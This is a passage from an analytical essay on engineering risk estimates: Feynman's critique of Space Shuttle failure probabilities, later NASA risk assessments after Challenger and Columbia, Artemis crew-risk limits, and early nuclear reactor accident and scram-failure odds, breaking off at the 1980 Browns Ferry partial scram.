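Feynman replied with the example of a bridge. Engineers may design a bridge to hold three times its expected load, in case the load is heavier or the material weaker than they think. If a beam then cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. Likewise, the booster designers had not intended the rings to erode. The damage also varied from joint to joint and flight to flight for reasons nobody understood, and comparing the damage on one flight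 with the amount that would be fatal does not measure that variation.

Officials also had a mathematical model of the erosion. It treated the gas as a jet striking the ring, and its heat calculation used ordinary physics. For the depth of erosion, the modellers used a formula fitted to data on a similar material:

erosion ∝ heat^0.58

They then adjusted other numbers until the model agreed with the erosion seen in flight. Feynman wrote that there was "nothing much so wrong with this as believing the answer". The original data points ranged from half to twice the values on the fitted curve, so the real erosion could easily be double the prediction.

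If the formula were exact, the heat would have to rise more than sixfold to turn erosion of a third of the ring's radius into erosion of the full radius. If the real erosion was twice the prediction, doubling the heat would be enough. Nobody could predict the heat that closely, because the strength of the jet of hot gas depended on holes in the putty that shielded the rings. The commission later found that NASA's leak test was making some of those holes.

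A wider error range around the formula's result would still not have accounted for blow-by, in which gas gets past a ring that has eroded only partly or not at all. This omission is a form of model uncertainty, which turned out to be the more important kind. Challenger launched at 29°F (−2°C); the coldest previous launch had been at 53°F (12°C). At a public hearing, Feynman put a piece of the rubber in iced water and showed that it did not spring back when he released it. The formula covered only how fast hot gas erodes rubber, so it could not be used to predict whether cold rubber would move quickly enough to close a gap.

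### The turbine-blade rule

Feynman found a similar drift in the rules for certifying the engines. NASA appears to have begun with a practice of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which required two sample engines to run without failure for twice as long as the engine NASA wanted to certify. Because technicians replaced major parts so often, NASA soon applied the rule to parts instead of whole engines.

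Blades in the fuel pump's turbine then began to crack. NASA measured their running time in seconds at full power, counting each second at the shuttle's usual, slightly lower setting as half a second. The earliest known cracks appeared at 1,375 seconds on this scale, and NASA made that the limit for all such blades. It defended this limit as cautious because one turbine had run for 3,800 seconds without cracking, and half of that is 1,900.

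Feynman found three errors in this argument. First, it relied on a single turbine, while two others that ran at least as long had 17 cracked blades between them. Second, it allowed blades to run for 1,375 seconds, the time of the earliest failure. The old rule would have allowed half that, about 690 seconds, which would have limited the blades to two missions instead of five. Third, it treated 1,375 seconds as the time the cracks formed, when it was the time inspectors found them. The last inspection without cracks had been at 1,100 seconds, and later tests produced some at 1,150.

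Finally, some at NASA proposed changing what counted as a failure. The FAA counted any crack, but they wanted to count only a blade that broke completely, and by that definition no engine had failed. They argued that cracks grew slowly enough for inspectors to find them between flights, so the problem was maintenance, not safety.

Feynman admitted that this might be true. Three engines had run for long periods with cracked blades and none had broken, and a new blade design seemed to have stopped the cracking. The episode still shows that NASA changed its standard after blades failed to meet it, though not that the engines were about to fail. With so few tests, NASA could not know how much safety it had given up.

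### The flight software

Feynman judged the shuttle's computers much more favorably. Four identical computers compared their results and shut out any that disagreed, and a fifth could take over for ascent or descent. Four identical computers protect against a fault in one of them but not against an error in the program they all run, which would be a common-cause failure. The system's reliability therefore depended heavily on how well NASA checked more than 250,000 lines of code.

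Programmers checked each new line of the shuttle's software, then each section, then the whole system. A separate group then tested the finished program as a suspicious customer would. If that group found an error, NASA treated it as very serious and investigated its cause, even though no flight had been in danger. The group had found such errors only about six times. Feynman rated both the checking and the attitude behind it "of the highest quality", and urged NASA to resist managers' suggestions that it could now save money on tests.

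Feynman gave no failure probability for the software, so this part of the appendix adds nothing to the estimate of 1 in 100, but it is useful as a comparison. He used the same test on the software, asking whether NASA had relaxed its standards as faults appeared, and found that it had not. This matters because he knew when he began that a booster had failed, and hindsight might have led him to find relaxed standards everywhere. He did not praise everything connected to the computers. Some temperature sensors failed from time to time, and NASA was still using them 18 months later, when two failed at once and forced it to call off a launch.

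### Whether the parts add up to 1 in 100

Feynman did not add his estimates together. If each of the two boosters fails once in 50 flights and the engines cause a failure once in 500, the total risk is about 1 in 24 per flight. The total falls to about 1 in 45 if each booster fails once in 100 flights, and to 1 in 250 if each fails once in 1,000, a reliability he doubted anyone could achieve. All three totals leave out the engines' known faults, the orbiter and the external tank. "Of the order of a percent" is a fair description of this range, though 1 in 100 is towards its optimistic end.

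His case against the managers' figure is stronger than his case for any particular alternative. Halving or doubling each of his adjustments would still give a risk hundreds of times higher than 1 in 100,000. The accident was also evidence against the managers' figure. The 24 safe flights had slightly favoured the managers, but a loss on the next flight was a thousand times more likely if the engineers were right. After that loss, someone who had begun with no preference would have put the odds at nearly 800 to 1 in the engineers' favour.

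### Why NASA accepted the warnings

Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' figure. They may have exaggerated the shuttle's safety to keep government money coming, or they may have sincerely believed the figure and communicated remarkably badly with their own engineers. In the lecture, he combined the two. He suggested that NASA needed a new project after Apollo to keep its staff together, so its leaders exaggerated how cheaply and how often the shuttle would fly. They then preferred not to hear about problems, because they could honestly reassure Congress if they didn't know of any. He called this only a theory and said many people had told him it was wrong.

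The sociologist Diane Vaughan had studied corporate misconduct, and according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she expected to find it at NASA too. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she concluded that the launch was a disastrous mistake and not the result of misconduct. She called the process behind it the "normalization of deviance".

Engineers repeatedly found damage that the design did not allow, formally recorded it as a possible danger, analysed it, and judged the risk acceptable. After each flight returned, they compared any new damage with what they had already accepted. Vaughan (2006), in *Changing NASA*, stresses that engineers took part in this and calculated the safety margins themselves. Erosion first appeared on the second shuttle flight. Later flights often had none, which suggested that the latest fix had worked. In the year before the accident,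 erosion occurred on seven of nine flights, and by then it seemed routine.

Feynman had described much of the same process, in which each safe flight became an argument for accepting the same damage again. He compared it to Russian roulette. Vaughan objected to that comparison in *The Columbia Accident* (2003), her testimony to the board that investigated the loss of Columbia, because it implies that people know they are gambling. In her view, those who approved the flights had analysed the damage, followed every rule, and believed that the seals were safe.

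Vaughan also had a different explanation for what senior managers did not know. They told the commission that they had been unaware of the seal problem. This astonished Feynman, because engineers at another laboratory had told him about it in a single briefing before the inquiry began. Vaughan argues that managers did get information from the formal reviews before each launch, but were told the engineers' conclusion that the risk was acceptable. The seals were in Criticality 1, the most serious category, but this did little to single them out, because the category at one point held 978 items.

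The night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting for warmer weather. They could not prove that cold had caused the earlier damage, and managers treated their concern as too subjective. Vaughan notes that this reversed the usual burden of proof, since engineers normally had to show that it was safe to fly. NASA had defended its risk estimate of 1 in 100,000 as engineering judgment, but it would not stop a launch on engineering judgment without data.

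Vaughan's account explains better than Feynman's why competent people kept flying with damaged seals, but it doesn't explain the figure of 1 in 100,000. If years of safe returns had made everyone confident, Marshall's engineers should have been confident too, but they put the risk from the engines alone at 1 in 300. Feynman's second explanation, that managers believed the figure and did not know what their engineers thought, could explain this difference and is compatible with most of what Vaughan found. There is less evidence for his first explanation. NASA had a financial motive to exaggerate, but neither Feynman's appendix nor his lecture identifies a manager who gave a number he privately disbelieved.

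The loss of Columbia gives Vaughan's account some further support. NASA had changed its procedures and safety organisation after Challenger, yet engineers and managers came to accept foam strikes much as their predecessors had accepted O-ring erosion. That is hard to blame on a few dishonest managers in 1986. The Columbia board agreed with her, but its agreement is not independent evidence, because she worked on its staff and largely wrote the chapter of its report that compares the two accidents. She also points out that worried engineers left a trail of memos about the O-rings before Challenger, but no such trail about the foam before Columbia.

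## What two lost shuttles and later studies showed

NASA lost two vehicles and fourteen astronauts in 135 shuttle flights between 1981 and 2011, or about one vehicle every 68 flights. Seventeen years after Challenger, Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February 2003 because foam insulation from the external tank had struck its left wing at launch.

### Scoring the rival figures

If every flight carried the same risk *p* and the flights were independent, the chance of exactly *k* losses in *n* flights is

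P(*k*) = C(*n*, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* flights fail. With *n* at 135, the formula gives these results:

| Assumed risk per flight | Expected losses | Chance of exactly two losses | Chance of two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 | 1 in 1.1 million | 1 in 1.1 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 in 11,000 | 1 in 11,000 |
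| 1 in 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.35 | 24% | 39% |
| 1 in 50 | 2.7 | 25% | 75% |
| 1 in 10 | 13.5 | 1 in 13,500 | over 99.9% |

This record all but rules out the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000. At that risk per flight, the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights was about one in a million, compared with 39% at the engineers' 1 in 100. The managers' estimate fits the record badly even if it covered only the boosters, which is the narrower reading that NASA's documents support. A booster destroyed one shuttle, and at 1 in 100,000 per flight the chance of that happening in 135 flights was about 1 in 740.

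The record fits a risk of 1 in 50 about as well as 1 in 100. The chance of exactly two losses, which is what happened, is almost the same under both figures. The last column is higher for 1 in 50 because the chance of two or more losses always rises with the assumed risk, so that column is useful only for rejecting figures that are too low. At 90% confidence, two losses in 135 flights are compatible with an average risk anywhere from about 1 in 380 to 1 in 22.

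The calculation also assumes a constant risk over thirty years, but the risk changed. NASA's analysts later concluded that the early flights had a risk of about 1 in 10, although a constant risk that high fits the full record very badly.

### NASA's estimates after Challenger

After the accident, NASA reviewed all its failure analyses for the shuttle, and its list of critical items grew from 2,369 to 4,686. NASA then needed a way to rank them. *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle* (Paté-Cornell and Dillon, 2001) describes strong resistance within the agency to using probabilities for this. Some people thought a full assessment would cost too much and that NASA should spend the money on strengthening the vehicle. Others considered estimates that drew on expert opinion too subjective.

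NASA began with two trial studies, one of the auxiliary power units and one of the system that pressurises the main propulsion tanks. The analysts found that a small number of items carried most of the risk, and they identified several important failure scenarios that NASA's earlier reviews had missed. Parts outside the most serious category contributed as much as 30% of the risk. The study of the power units also showed that a spare unit could do harm. The units run on hydrazine, which can leak and burn, so an extra unit protected against one failure but added another place for a fire to start.

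The plutonium aboard Galileo then forced NASA to pay for an independent assessment of a whole launch. Its median estimate was 1 in 78, although the analysts still judged the danger to the public from plutonium to be low. Later studies covered more of the mission:

| Date | Estimated risk per flight | Scope | 90% band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988–89 | 1 in 78 (median) | Launch only, for Galileo | – |
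| 1995 | 1 in 131 (mean), 1 in 145 (median) | All phases, without meteoroids and orbital debris | about 1 in 76 to 1 in 230 |
| 1998 | 1 in 234 | Limited | – |
| 2006 | 1 in 67 (mean) | Liftoff to landing, with launch debris, meteoroids and orbital debris | 1 in 45 to 1 in 100 |
| 2009 | 1 in 85 (mean) | As in 2006, plus docking, aborted launches, repair in orbit and crew rescue | 1 in 59 to 1 in 123 |

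Benjamin and colleagues reproduce a NASA chart that dates the estimate of 1 in 131 to 1985, before Challenger, but the correct year is 1995. The New York Times' *NASA Puts Shuttle Mission's Risk at 1 in 100* (2005) gives a fuller series. The estimated risk was 1 in 50 when flights resumed in 1988, then fell to 1 in 145, 1 in 161 and a low in 1998, which the newspaper gives as 1 in 254. It rose to 1 in 123 in the early 2000s and about 1 in 100 by 2005.

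Much of this movement came from changes in what the analysts counted. The 1995 study left out meteoroids and orbital debris, which includes fragments of old satellites and rockets. NASA's own rule allowed the risk from these objects to reach 1 in 200 on any one mission. *Risk Management Strategy*, a National Academies report, calculates that adding this maximum to the other risks raises the mean from 1 in 131 to 1 in 79. The committee accepted that the true risk from these objects might be only 1 in 400, which would give a mean of about 1 in 99. NASA's rule still allowed this one hazard to be about two-thirds as large as all the risks in the assessment combined, and the committee found that the agency had put little effort into understanding it.

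*2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, by Hamlin, Canga and colleagues, summarises the last assessment in the table, to which nearly 200 engineers, astronauts, instructors, analysts and managers contributed. The assessment put the risk of a main engine destroying the shuttle at 1 in 652 per flight, slightly lower than Feynman's minimum of 1 in 500 and about 150 times higher than management's figure. It put the risk from the solid rocket motors at 1 in 1,530. Feynman had doubted that anyone could get the risk for a solid rocket below 1 in 1,000, and each flight used two. NASA redesigned the boosters after Challenger, and they did not fail in the 110 flights that followed. The improvement is plausible, but that record shows only that the risk was below about 1 in 37, so the flights alone could not confirm it.

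Hamlin and colleagues write that their result of 1 in 85 "highly agrees with flight history", which had two losses in 129 flights, or about 1 in 65. This is a weak test of the model because they built it knowing about both accidents. They also intended 1 in 85 to describe the shuttle as it was in 2009, while 1 in 65 averages over every earlier version.

The band is also surprisingly narrow, extending only a factor of about 1.4 either side of the mean. The analysts could draw on more data about components than about lost shuttles, but a band calculated from component data leaves out model uncertainty. The upper end of the 1995 band was 1 in 76. In 2006 a new study's mean estimate was 1 in 67, above that band, partly because the shuttle had changed and partly because the study counted more hazards.

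### Why the 1998 figure was too low

The estimate of 1 in 234 came from formal analysis rather than a manager's intuition. NASA had by then adopted fault trees, event trees and uncertainty calculations, and its administrator had asked in 1996 for an assessment by the agency's own experts. NASA lost Columbia five years after the estimate.

The loss of Columbia does not by itself prove the estimate of 1 in 234 wrong. The shuttle flew 88 times from the return to flight in 1988 through Columbia's last mission, and at a risk of 1 in 234 per flight, the chance of at least one loss was 31%. The way NASA was building its models is better evidence against the estimate.

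The estimate probably came from a program called QRAS, whose first version NASA headquarters and the University of Maryland produced in 1998. A team at the Johnson Space Center used it to analyse the orbiter, and a team at Marshall used it to analyse the engines, boosters and external tank. Both teams worked upwards from individual parts, and the program combined their results. According to Paté-Cornell and Dillon, a review panel found that the program treated accident sequences as independent even when they shared events, could not build fault trees, and did not properly handle common causes or damage from outside. Some analysts had to do part of the work without it.

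Dividing the shuttle this way made the danger to Columbia especially hard to find. Foam falling from the tank counted as a minor fault in the tank, which had already done most of its job, and as an outside event for the orbiter. NASA had included some links between the two teams' models, but a fault that starts in one part and kills the crew by damaging another is still easy to miss. In 2001, Paté-Cornell and Dillon used the example of debris from the tank's insulation striking the heat shield to argue that analysts must also work down from the whole vehicle.

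The teams also analyzed only parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle, either directly or after the loss of one backup. If the remaining parts contributed 30% of the total risk, as the earlier trials suggested they might, including them would have raised the estimated risk from 1 in 234 to only about 1 in 164.

Debris had a larger effect. The 2006 assessment put the risk from launch debris at 1 in 250 and the risk from meteoroids and orbital debris at 1 in 320, together nearly half of the total. Adding both to the 1998 estimate gives 1 in 88, close to the figures that NASA published after Columbia. If the 1998 estimate included almost nothing for either hazard, these two omissions could account for most of the gap.

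In *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, Williams, Ross and Nieberding attribute much of the optimism in shuttle assessments to the neglect of human causes, such as poor testing and engineering mistakes. They reviewed more than fifty failures of launchers, spacecraft and other large systems, and found human error behind most of them. It was certainly present in both shuttle accidents. But their conclusion depends on how they classified causes. NASA could also have found the missing debris risk without a theory of human error, by asking what might fall off the tank and where it would land.

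### Reconstructing the risk of past flights

Near the end of the programme, NASA used its newest model to estimate how dangerous the earlier flights had been. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used lessons from thirty years of flights, put the old design features back into the model, and recalculated the risk at important points in the shuttle's history. The estimated risk was about 1 in 12 for the first flight and about 1 in 10 by the time of Challenger.

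By these figures, the engineers had also been too optimistic. Their estimate of 1 in 100 was about ten times too low for the flights of the mid-1980s, and the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 was about ten thousand times too low.

Hamlin found that the risk fell in steps rather than smoothly with experience. It barely improved over the first 25 flights, because NASA had not dealt with the main dangers. According to Benjamin and colleagues, the redesign after Challenger cut the risk by about 40%, which lowers 1 in 10 to about 1 in 17. Smaller reductions followed. In the late 1990s NASA had to stop using Freon to apply the tank's foam, and more debris began to strike the orbiter. The extra debris raised the total risk by about 80%, around the time NASA's published estimate was most optimistic. The changes after Columbia then cut the risk by about 35%. By the last flights it was 1 in 90, so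 on Hamlin's reconstruction the shuttle never became as safe as the 1998 figure implied.

Press reports gave a slightly different figure for the first flights. Pearlman (2011), in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*, quotes the newspaper Florida Today, which reported a risk of 1 in 9 for each of the first nine missions and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16. The 1 in 12 figure appears in the table that Benjamin and colleagues reproduce from the study and in Orr (2015), *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors*, which cites Hamlin's paper. The newspaper published its story in February 2011, seven months before Hamlin presented the paper, so the analysts may have revised the figure. The difference matters little, since nobody can know the risk of a 1981 flight to within a third.

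Williams and colleagues label the reconstructed values "actual" risk, but the values come from a model. If the risk had been 1 in 10 on each of the first 25 flights, the expected number of losses would have been 2.5, and NASA had one. The chance of one or none would have been 27%, so the record is consistent with the reconstruction, but it fits a lower risk better. Exactly one loss is nearly twice as likely at 1 in 25 as at 1 in 10.

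John Shannon, who managed the shuttle programme in 2011, told Florida Today that "there was no way to know at the time" what the real risk was. He was right about the exact number, but NASA could have known that 1 in 100,000 was wrong. Benjamin and colleagues calculate that a detailed assessment before Challenger's last flight would have put the risk at about 1 in 50, even though it would have found only about a fifth of the reconstructed risk. NASA also had other evidence, including Teledyne's study of the boosters. Paté-Cornell and Dillon cite a later analysis showing that the near-failures before Challenger pointed to a much higher risk than NASA's estimate.

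The reconstruction also includes a figure for the flight software, the one part of the shuttle that Feynman had praised without estimating its risk. On the first flight, the estimated chance of a software error killing the crew despite their ejection seats was 1 in 600, making it the seventh-largest risk. Orr, who worked on testing that software, reports that it still contained over 300 errors when NASA lost Challenger, and that the programmers found them over the following 25 years. Most could not have killed anyone. One that could have was present on nearly every mission up to Challenger's last, but only an exceptional sequence of engine failures and aborts would have triggered it. By 2011 the estimated software risk had fallen to 1 in 4,400. Feynman was right to admire the process, which kept finding errors, but more remained in the software than he could have known.

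### The heat-tile study

Debris had been hitting the orbiter since its first flight. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reports that NASA had to replace more than 300 heat tiles after Columbia's first mission in 1981, although the design rules required that the tank shed no debris. *External tank experts recount two decades of debris shedding* (Harwood, 2003) reports that each mission left an average of about 30 marks more than an inch across. In December 1988 Atlantis returned with such heavy damage along its lower right side that NASA appointed a team to investigate. The team published its findings as *Orbiter TPS Damage Review Team*.

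Tile damage on several missions led NASA to commission a risk study from Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, a risk analyst at Stanford University, and Paul Fischbeck. They reported in 1990 and published the work in 1994 as *Risk Management for the Tiles of the Space Shuttle*. The tiles protect the orbiter's skin from the heat of re-entry. By then only two had come off in flight, neither with serious results, so the accident record gave almost nothing to count. Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck divided the orbiter's surface into zones and estimated the risk in each from a chain of four probabilities:

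risk = P(a tile comes off) × P(its neighbours follow) × P(heat burns through the gap) × P(a vital system beneath fails)

A tile could come off because of a weak bond or a debris strike. The other three probabilities depended on earlier events, so a larger gap made burn-through more likely.

The tiles on the underside accounted for about 10% of the total risk of losing a shuttle. About 85% of that risk came from 15% of the tiles. On average, a tile in this critical group was some 32 times as dangerous as one outside it. Some of the riskiest tiles were outside the hottest areas, because the ranking also depended on where debris would strike and what lay under the shuttle's skin. Technicians who inspected tiles by temperature alone would have spent some of their time on less critical tiles.

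Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck advised NASA to check the bonds of the most critical tiles and to reinforce the insulation on the external tank and boosters, so that less of it would break off and hit the tiles. They calculated that these measures could cut the tile risk by about 70%, which would reduce the shuttle's total risk by roughly 7%.

Three NASA centres responded differently to the study. According to Paté-Cornell in *Diagnosing the Shuttle Disaster* (Stanford Magazine, 2003), the Kennedy Space Center ran special tests on the critical zones. She heard that Marshall had reinforced how the tank's foam was attached. She was told that Johnson "decided our report was not a reason to add anything" to tile maintenance. Most of this is second-hand, and it comes from the study's lead author, but it matches the division of responsibility that she and Dillon describe. Marshall managed the tank and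 Kennedy looked after the tiles, so one centre could stop the foam from falling and another repaired the damage.

The study did not predict the Columbia accident exactly. Foam broke the front edge of the wing, according to the board's findings, reprinted by Spaceflight Now. That edge was made of reinforced carbon panels, not tiles, so the study did not cover it. Paté-Cornell herself first suspected the tiles. The study probably also underestimated the danger, at least for the shuttle that flew in 2003. Launch debris made up about 27% of the risk in the 2006 assessment, compared with 10% in 1990 for all tile failures, including those that involved no debris. Some of that increase was real, because the tank shed more foam after NASA changed how it applied the foam.

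Even so, thirteen years before the accident, two outside analysts had identified foam from the tank as a threat to the heat shield and recommended a practical way to reduce the danger. They found the threat by tracing how a fault in one part of the vehicle could affect another.

NASA did not keep up this kind of analysis. The board found that the agency's tools could not properly assess debris damage to the heat shield during a mission. The board writes in *The Accident's Organizational Causes* that safety staff often accepted critical risks "without qualitative or quantitative support", even when better tools were available.

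When flights resumed in July 2005, a large piece of foam came off Discovery's tank but missed the orbiter. *NASA's PAL Ramp Foam Problem a Lesson in Failure, Shuttle Chief Says* (2005) quotes shuttle chief Wayne Hale: "Our mistake was that we thought we understood the mechanism for foam loss." NASA made further changes to the tank. Crews inspected the heat shield in orbit and could repair some damage or wait for rescue. By 2009 NASA's estimate of the debris risk had fallen about 70%, to 1 in 840. Hamlin and colleagues attribute half of that reduction to the tank changes and half to inspection, repair and rescue.

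### How NASA states crew risk for Artemis

NASA now sets a limit on crew risk in advance, and its limit for returning astronauts to the moon allows far more risk than an airliner flight. In March 2026 the agency's inspector general reported on the landers that SpaceX and Blue Origin are building for the Artemis moon programme. According to Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency's management of moon lander risk*, the threshold for losing the crew on each of the first two landings is about 1 in 40 for operations at the moon and 1 in 30 for the whole mission. This leaves about 1 in 120 for the rest of the journey. Two missions at the limit would carry a 6.6% chance of losing at least one crew.

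The overall limit is three times the risk that NASA calculated for the last shuttle flights and more than 3,000 times the figure its managers once defended. A moon landing is more dangerous than a trip to Earth orbit, so the higher limit does not mean that NASA is more careless. NASA is now willing to publish an uncomfortable risk figure, which it was unwilling to do after Apollo.

But 1 in 30 is only a goal, as 1 in 100,000 was when Silveira described it to Congress. Showing by flight alone that the landers meet it would take about 90 missions without a loss. NASA plans two landings in 2028, so it will have to rely on tests and analysis, and the inspector general found weaknesses in both. The report, announced as *Artemis Lander Program Faces Schedule Delays and Unmitigated Crew Safety Risks*, identifies gaps in testing and in the study of how a crew might survive after a serious accident.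 NASA could not rescue astronauts stranded in space or on the moon. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* reports that the uncrewed trial landings will not follow the principle of "test like you fly", and that the inspector general was not satisfied that SpaceX's lander would let the crew take manual control.

The inspector general finished the report before NASA reorganised the programme on 27 February 2026. The new plan adds a mission in 2027 to practise docking with one or both landers in Earth orbit, which should reveal some faults before a crew depends on a lander at the moon.

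New vehicles also tend to be more dangerous than their assessments suggest. Cross and Vesely (a co-author of the *Fault Tree Handbook*) explain in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* that a PRA usually describes a mature vehicle, after testing and flight have exposed its early faults. For new rockets, they propose estimating the risk from the early flights of older ones, much as Ullian and Feynman did for the boosters. The landers have fewer precedents. SpaceX's lander needs an estimated 10 to 20 tanker flights to refuel it in Earth orbit, and nobody has attempted refuelling on that scale, according to Spaceflight Now.

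## Reactor accident odds before 1975

In the almost two decades before the Reactor Safety Study, experts' highest and lowest odds for a major reactor accident differed by a factor of trillions. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, had to judge between them.

Officials hoped to be able to defend a figure of one in a million for the probability of a reactor accident. In 1950 a safety committee was worried about runaway accidents at Hanford, the AEC's plutonium works in Washington state. According to Wellock, the committee said that proof of a one-in-a-million probability would settle its concerns. General Electric, which ran the site, had too little operating experience to prove this.

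### WASH-740 and its update

In 1957 Congress was deciding whether the government should insure nuclear plants, because private insurers would cover only $60 million of damage. Congress asked how likely a major accident was and how much harm it could do. The Atomic Energy Commission responded with *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, better known as WASH-740. For the report, scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated what would happen if a reactor lost its cooling water and both the emergency cooling and the containment building failed. In the worst case, the accident would kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion of damage.

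The odds came from a poll of experts. Wellock puts them at about one in a million per reactor-year. Walker (1992), in *Containing the Atom*, reports a range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. With 100 reactors, that range runs from one such accident every thousand years to one every ten million years. The AEC admitted that nobody knew, or ever would know, "the exact magnitude of this low probability".

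Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked for an update in 1964. Reactors had grown and held more radioactive material, so the consequences of an accident looked worse. One Brookhaven estimate reached 45,000 deaths. The laboratory declined to estimate the probability of an accident because it had too little data, so Clifford Beck, who led the work for the AEC's regulatory staff, asked a contractor, Planning Research Corporation, to do it.

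The company had data from about 1,500 reactor-years of American operation. It was 95% certain that the probability of a catastrophe was at most 1 in 500 per reactor-year, which is what the 3/*n* rule gives for 1,500 reactor-years without one. Its analysts believed the true figure was lower. The 1-in-500 figure was an upper limit, but Wellock treats it as a forecast when he remarks that, if it was correct, a fleet of 1,000 reactors could have two major accidents a year.

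A second method combined judgment, some failure data and diagrams of the reactor's systems. It produced accident probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ per reactor-year. At the lower figure, a single reactor would run, on average, for several hundred thousand times the age of the universe between accidents.

The two results are far apart but do not contradict each other, because a record without accidents gives only an upper limit on the probability of one. That limit falls only as fast as reactors accumulate years of service. An analyst working from diagrams can lower the estimate a thousandfold without new operating data by counting one more backup that fails once in 1,000 demands, provided that it fails independently of the others.

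Beck also had evidence that reactors had had hundreds of minor incidents in the previous seven years, including cracks and corrosion in pressure vessels, control rods, pipes and valves. Several could have led to serious accidents. The incidents aren't enough to calculate a probability, but they cast doubt on the lowest figures, which implied that a reactor would fail once in 100 million years. The regulatory staff concluded that the estimates were useless.

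The AEC never published the update. It told the Joint Committee in a two-page letter that a major accident was very unlikely but that the damage could be "substantially more" than in WASH-740. According to Walker, the commissioners feared that the worst-case figures would slow the growth of nuclear power. Commissioner John Palfrey at first argued for publication. He pointed out that the AEC was treating the risk as small enough to impose on cities, while the companies that built and ran reactors found it too large to bear without government insurance.

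### One in 400 trillion

The widest disagreement was about the emergency shutdown system. Pumps stop and valves close by accident at every nuclear plant, and some of these upsets require the reactor to shut down within seconds. In this rapid shutdown, called a scram, the system drives control rods into the core to stop the chain reaction. If the rods fail to go in, pressure can rise enough to threaten the reactor vessel, and the core may melt.

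In 1969 E. P. Epler, a consultant to the AEC's safety advisers, estimated that scrams failed about once in 1,000 attempts. Each plant had an upset that required a scram about once a year. With 1,000 reactors, as some then expected, the United States would therefore have about one failed scram a year. General Electric, which made boiling water reactors, put the probability of failure at 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁵, or about 1 in 400 trillion. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the AEC, called this "nonsense" and told his superiors that the company was using "fake probabilities". Another consultant found the staff's figure of 1 in 1,000 entirely reasonable and General Electric's entirely unreasonable. Estimates by experts in the United States, Canada and Britain ranged from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000.

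The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Anticipated Transients Without Scram for Light Water Reactors* (1978), a staff report, explains that earlier analyses reached extremely small numbers by assuming that failures were independent. The arithmetic is easy to reproduce with invented figures. Suppose that a scram fails only if five devices all fail, and that each fails once in 1,000 demands:

(1/1,000)⁵ = 10⁻¹⁵

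That is one in 1,000 trillion, even though each of the five devices has only ordinary reliability. If 1% of each device's failures had a cause that disabled all five, the chance of all five failing together would be about 1 in 100,000, or ten billion times higher. Shared causes would account for most of that chance, as they did for the two backup pumps.

A common-cause failure had already occurred in 1963 at Kahl, a small boiling water reactor in West Germany. General Electric had supplied the design and components of its shutdown system, which used relays, or electrically operated switches. A current through each relay's coil held its contacts closed, and cutting the current was supposed to open them and release the rods. Engineers considered this fail-safe because a power cut would also shut the reactor down.

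Kahl's staff replaced all the relays, and the new ones passed their tests. About two weeks later, a routine test found that every scram relay had failed. The manufacturer had not heated a protective coating long enough or at a high enough temperature to cure it. In service, the warmth of the coils hardened the coating and glued the contacts shut, so cutting the current no longer opened them. The initial test could not have caught the fault, because the coating took time to harden. The relays were of the same make and all carried current continuously, so they all failed together. The design had a long record of success, and the trouble seems to have begun when the manufacturer moved production to another factory.

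Staff at a new reactor in Monticello, Minnesota, found the same defect before the plant began operating. Analysts might have included a factory's relocation in a fault tree after Kahl, but they probably wouldn't have thought of it before.

### Whether a repaired fault still counts

The industry's Electric Power Research Institute left Kahl out of its estimate because the manufacturer had corrected the fault. The regulators replied with the example of a system that has ten hidden faults, each of which appears once in 10,000 reactor-years. One of them will probably appear within the first 1,000, but fixing it removes only a tenth of the risk. This reply is persuasive for a system that rarely fails, but less so for one with many frequent faults, such as a new rocket, where each repair removes a large share of the risk.

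The staff counted nearly 700 reactor-years at comparable plants and one failure, at Kahl. If operators test the system monthly, a fault that appears at random goes undetected for half a month on average. At one failure per 700 reactor-years, the system would be out of action about 1/17,000 of the time. The staff's own range for the chance of failure was 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 per demand.

By 1978, General Electric had raised its estimate by a factor of about 300 million. In slides it showed the regulators, General Electric (1978) put the probability at 0.8 × 10⁻⁶ per demand, based on a study that took eight person-years and considered 72 common causes.

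| Estimate | Probability that a scram fails when needed |
|---|---|
| General Electric, early claim | 1 in 400 trillion |
| General Electric, 1978 | 1 in 1.25 million |
| Electric Power Research Institute (median) | 1 in 330,000 |
| AEC staff, 1973 (median) | 1 in 14,000 |
| NRC staff, 1978 (median) | 1 in 9,000 |
| Epler, 1969 | 1 in 1,000 |

Neither side could settle the matter by waiting, because by the staff's calculation it would take 58,000 reactor-years without a failure to show a failure probability of one in a million with even 50% confidence. The staff left out a failure at Hanford's N Reactor, whose design was unlike that of commercial plants. *Investigation of N Reactor Scram of September 30, 1970* records that the reactor's safety rods did not respond to an automatic signal and that a separate backup system shut it down. The backup worked by a different method, so it gave a kind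 of protection that extra copies of the same device do not.

### Browns Ferry and Salem

On 28 June 1980, operators at Browns Ferry 3, a General Electric boiling water reactor in Alabama, started a manual scram during a planned shutdown, but 76 of the reactor's 185 control rods stayed partly out of the core. *Anticipated Transient Without Scram* (Lochbaum, 2018) reports that a second attempt left 59 rods partly out, a third left 47, and the fourth, an automatic scram, fully inserted them all. The sequence took nearly 15 minutes.

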